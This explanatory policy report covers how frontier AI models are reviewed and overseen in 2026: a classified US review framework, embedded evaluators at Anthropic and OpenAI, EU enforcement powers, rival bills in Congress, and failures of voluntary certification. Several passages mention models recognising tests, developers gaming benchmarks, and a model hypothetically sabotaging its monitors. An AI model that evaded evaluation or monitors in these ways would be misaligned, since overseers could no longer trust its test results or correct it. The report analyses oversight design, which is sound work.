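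In September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy favours the largest companies and leaves Congress to write laws without knowing how the existing review works. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. This argument is weaker for open-source developers, who are exempt from review, but it still applies to small companies with closed models.

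The letter concedes that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts. A developer that knew the test tasks could train its model on them, which would make the score meaningless. One that knew the threshold could aim just below it. Published tasks might also point criminals towards useful kinds of attack. These are reasons to withhold the tasks, the answers and perhaps the threshold, but not to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes or whether a developer can contest it.

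The argument for a fast review is that defenders need new models too. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, the hospital cannot use it during the review. Attackers cannot use it either, so the delay does little harm if no rival model is as capable. It does much more harm when a competitor or a foreign developer is about to release a similar model without a review. The three-step design is a sensible response because it gives some defenders access before the public, but its value depends on which defenders the government and the developer choose.

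### One agency as standard-setter and examiner

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects mainly that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. In European product certification, by contrast, standards committees write the tests and notified bodies apply them.

Under the order, three departments develop the benchmark, and the NSA director has to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director. But none of them can overrule the NSA director or order a second test. If the NSA wrongly puts a model above the threshold, a cooperative developer loses up to 30 days. If it wrongly puts a model below the threshold, the model is released without the early access meant to protect hospitals and banks, and outsiders cannot detect the error because the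 benchmark is classified.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It admits that this would take extra time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, qualified staff and government contracts. The centres don't rely on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting pressure from the agency whose work they check.

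The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners. At present, a regional hospital group that asks for early access and does not get it cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or had no contacts in Washington.

### The federal testing centre

The government also has a civilian testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the Commerce Department and has a role in the framework. Under an earlier name, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited these agreements in a letter that month and recommended reviewing developers rather than individual models, since a system's abilities also depend on the tools and computing power around the model.

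CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on two anonymous former officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

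Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, since it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Neither report gives an example of a changed finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice one. Congress began asking in August why it stopped. Publishing results again would do more to answer the critics than moving the staff back to the Commerce Department.

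### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a model can do harm inside the company before release and can often tell when it is being tested. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo would gain work if outside evaluators had wider access, but the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development, supports its argument.

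Anthropic announced in October that it would give a team from METR access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to study the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also asks evaluators not to hold its shares or depend on it financially.

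*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the access Anthropic gives six METR researchers. They get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

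The comparison with bank inspectors is fair only with regard to access. Bank inspectors work for an authority that can give the bank orders, and they are there whether or not the bank agrees. Anthropic invited METR, which can only publish its findings.

In METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a much broader range of material than the categories it had announced. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

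That is a legitimate aim, and safety advocates could share it, since faster competitors would leave less time for safety work. The redactions still matter, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. This is still better than relying on a company's own rating, because METR does not sell the model and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

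### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's pilot projects with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in November. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

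The Apollo Research and Transluce projects are narrower than METR's work at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, tests and how staff use the models, and whether monitors would notice reasoning related to such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to study how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Six weeks may be enough to judge a set of tests, but not to follow a model from early training to release.

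NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of evaluators. He thinks the pilot may satisfy a weaker pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September. They promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they do.

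The advantage of a narrow scope is that readers know what the evaluators looked at. The main danger is that a company later cites the result as if it covered the whole model. Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which makes such misrepresentation harder.

Neither company gives its evaluators a say in the release. If Apollo found in its third month that a model was sabotaging its monitors, Apollo could tell OpenAI and, after any agreed delay, the public, but OpenAI would decide whether to continue.

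### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents from the provider. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model through its usual interface or by other means, including the source code.

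Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require providers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the Commission will usually learn about a problem from a document or an incident. A recall works less well for open models than for toys, because it does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission's powers apply at that stage, when the break-ins of 2026 took place.

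The Commission combines several roles, much like the NSA. It approved the code of practice that companies can use to show compliance, judges whether they comply, and imposes the fines. But in Europe, anyone can read the Act and the code, and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The United States could also let others check the NSA's decisions without publishing any test tasks.

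### Rival proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would replace the voluntary review with something stronger. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power to stop a release | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | In dispute | The government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could go to court | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
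| Cantwell's framework | Government and third parties, with independent audits | Undecided; perhaps civil or criminal penalties | Principles published in October, without a bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| Google's proposal | An industry-backed body under federal supervision | None, as the audits would be voluntary | A company's suggestion |

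The first proposal would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the main dispute is over who runs the tests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes one possible division of labour. Government experts would test whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon, since such tests require secret knowledge, and private evaluators would test whether agents deceive their operators.

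Supporters of a power to block releases can point out that every other arrangement relies on the company's consent. The government stopped two models in June anyway, which strengthens their case, because a law would at least set criteria and involve a judge. Opponents worry that officials would use the power for political ends or delay models that defenders need. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have reportedly argued against early restrictions on models, partly because these could leave the market to a few closed developers. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for a government power to block risky training, the presidential adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

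Whether a release can be stopped depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. A medical device manufacturer must satisfy the FDA before it can sell. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* describes a draft under which the government would have to prove the danger. Safety tests seldom provide that kind of proof. If a model recognises most tests as tests, for example, a court has little reason to call a catastrophe imminent, but the public also has little reason to feel safe. Such a model goes on sale if the burden is on the government, but if the burden is on the company, it may stay off the market for years even though it is harmless. A middle course would let the government order a short delay on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence for a permanent ban.

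Whether to license evaluators is debated less but may matter as much. If evaluators need no licence, a developer could hire whichever one is cheapest or most lenient. Under a licensing scheme, though, the government could threaten to withdraw the licence of an evaluator that embarrassed it, and the few organisations with the necessary skills might spend months on paperwork. The risk of political pressure would be smaller if an independent body issued the licences, as accreditation bodies do for certifiers in Europe. With an industry body, the risk would instead be influence from developers. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the administration may allow leading companies to set up such a body to write safety and security standards. The companies know the technology best, but they would be writing the rules for their own products.

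### Seals for the least trustworthy

There is some evidence that when a certifier is too lenient, the sites it certifies can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. He matched a list of its customers against automated checks of about half a million popular sites for harmful downloads and for spam after a visitor signed up. Of the sites with a seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

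Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a dubious site gains a lot. Dubious sites therefore have the strongest reason to apply, and a certifier that hardly checks won't stop them. Part of the gap could arise because sites that ask for personal data are more likely both to want a seal and to misuse the data, but the gap persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Sites certified by a stricter programme, run by the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised.

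The study does not show that AI certificates attract bad companies. Nearly 95% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were fine, and a thorough examination by a notified body is much harder to pass than TRUSTe's was. But the reason for the study's result also applies to AI certification, so a buyer should ask how many applicants a certifier turns away. Voluntary evaluation of leading AI models probably attracts the more careful developers at present, because companies that invite METR into their offices take a risk that a careless developer would avoid. The least careful developers may therefore never appear in METR's reports.

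### New York's missing audits

A compulsory audit should prevent this kind of self-selection, unless companies can decide whether the law applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer who uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

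In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%). The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that its tool is exempt and does not have to tell anyone.

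Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and American employers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. If a tool selects 20% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. The law does not forbid such a tool, but publishing the figure would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. Employers therefore have a good reason to publish high ratios and to avoid publishing low ones by deciding that the law does not apply to them. The researchers suggest that this freedom may explain the favourable results, in which case the published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

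Even an honest auditor would miss the problem with the hypothetical CV-ranking tool from the first section, because the law does not require audits to cover career gaps, age or disability.

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls never reached the right department. Few employers had told applicants that software was involved, so applicants would seldom have had a reason to call.
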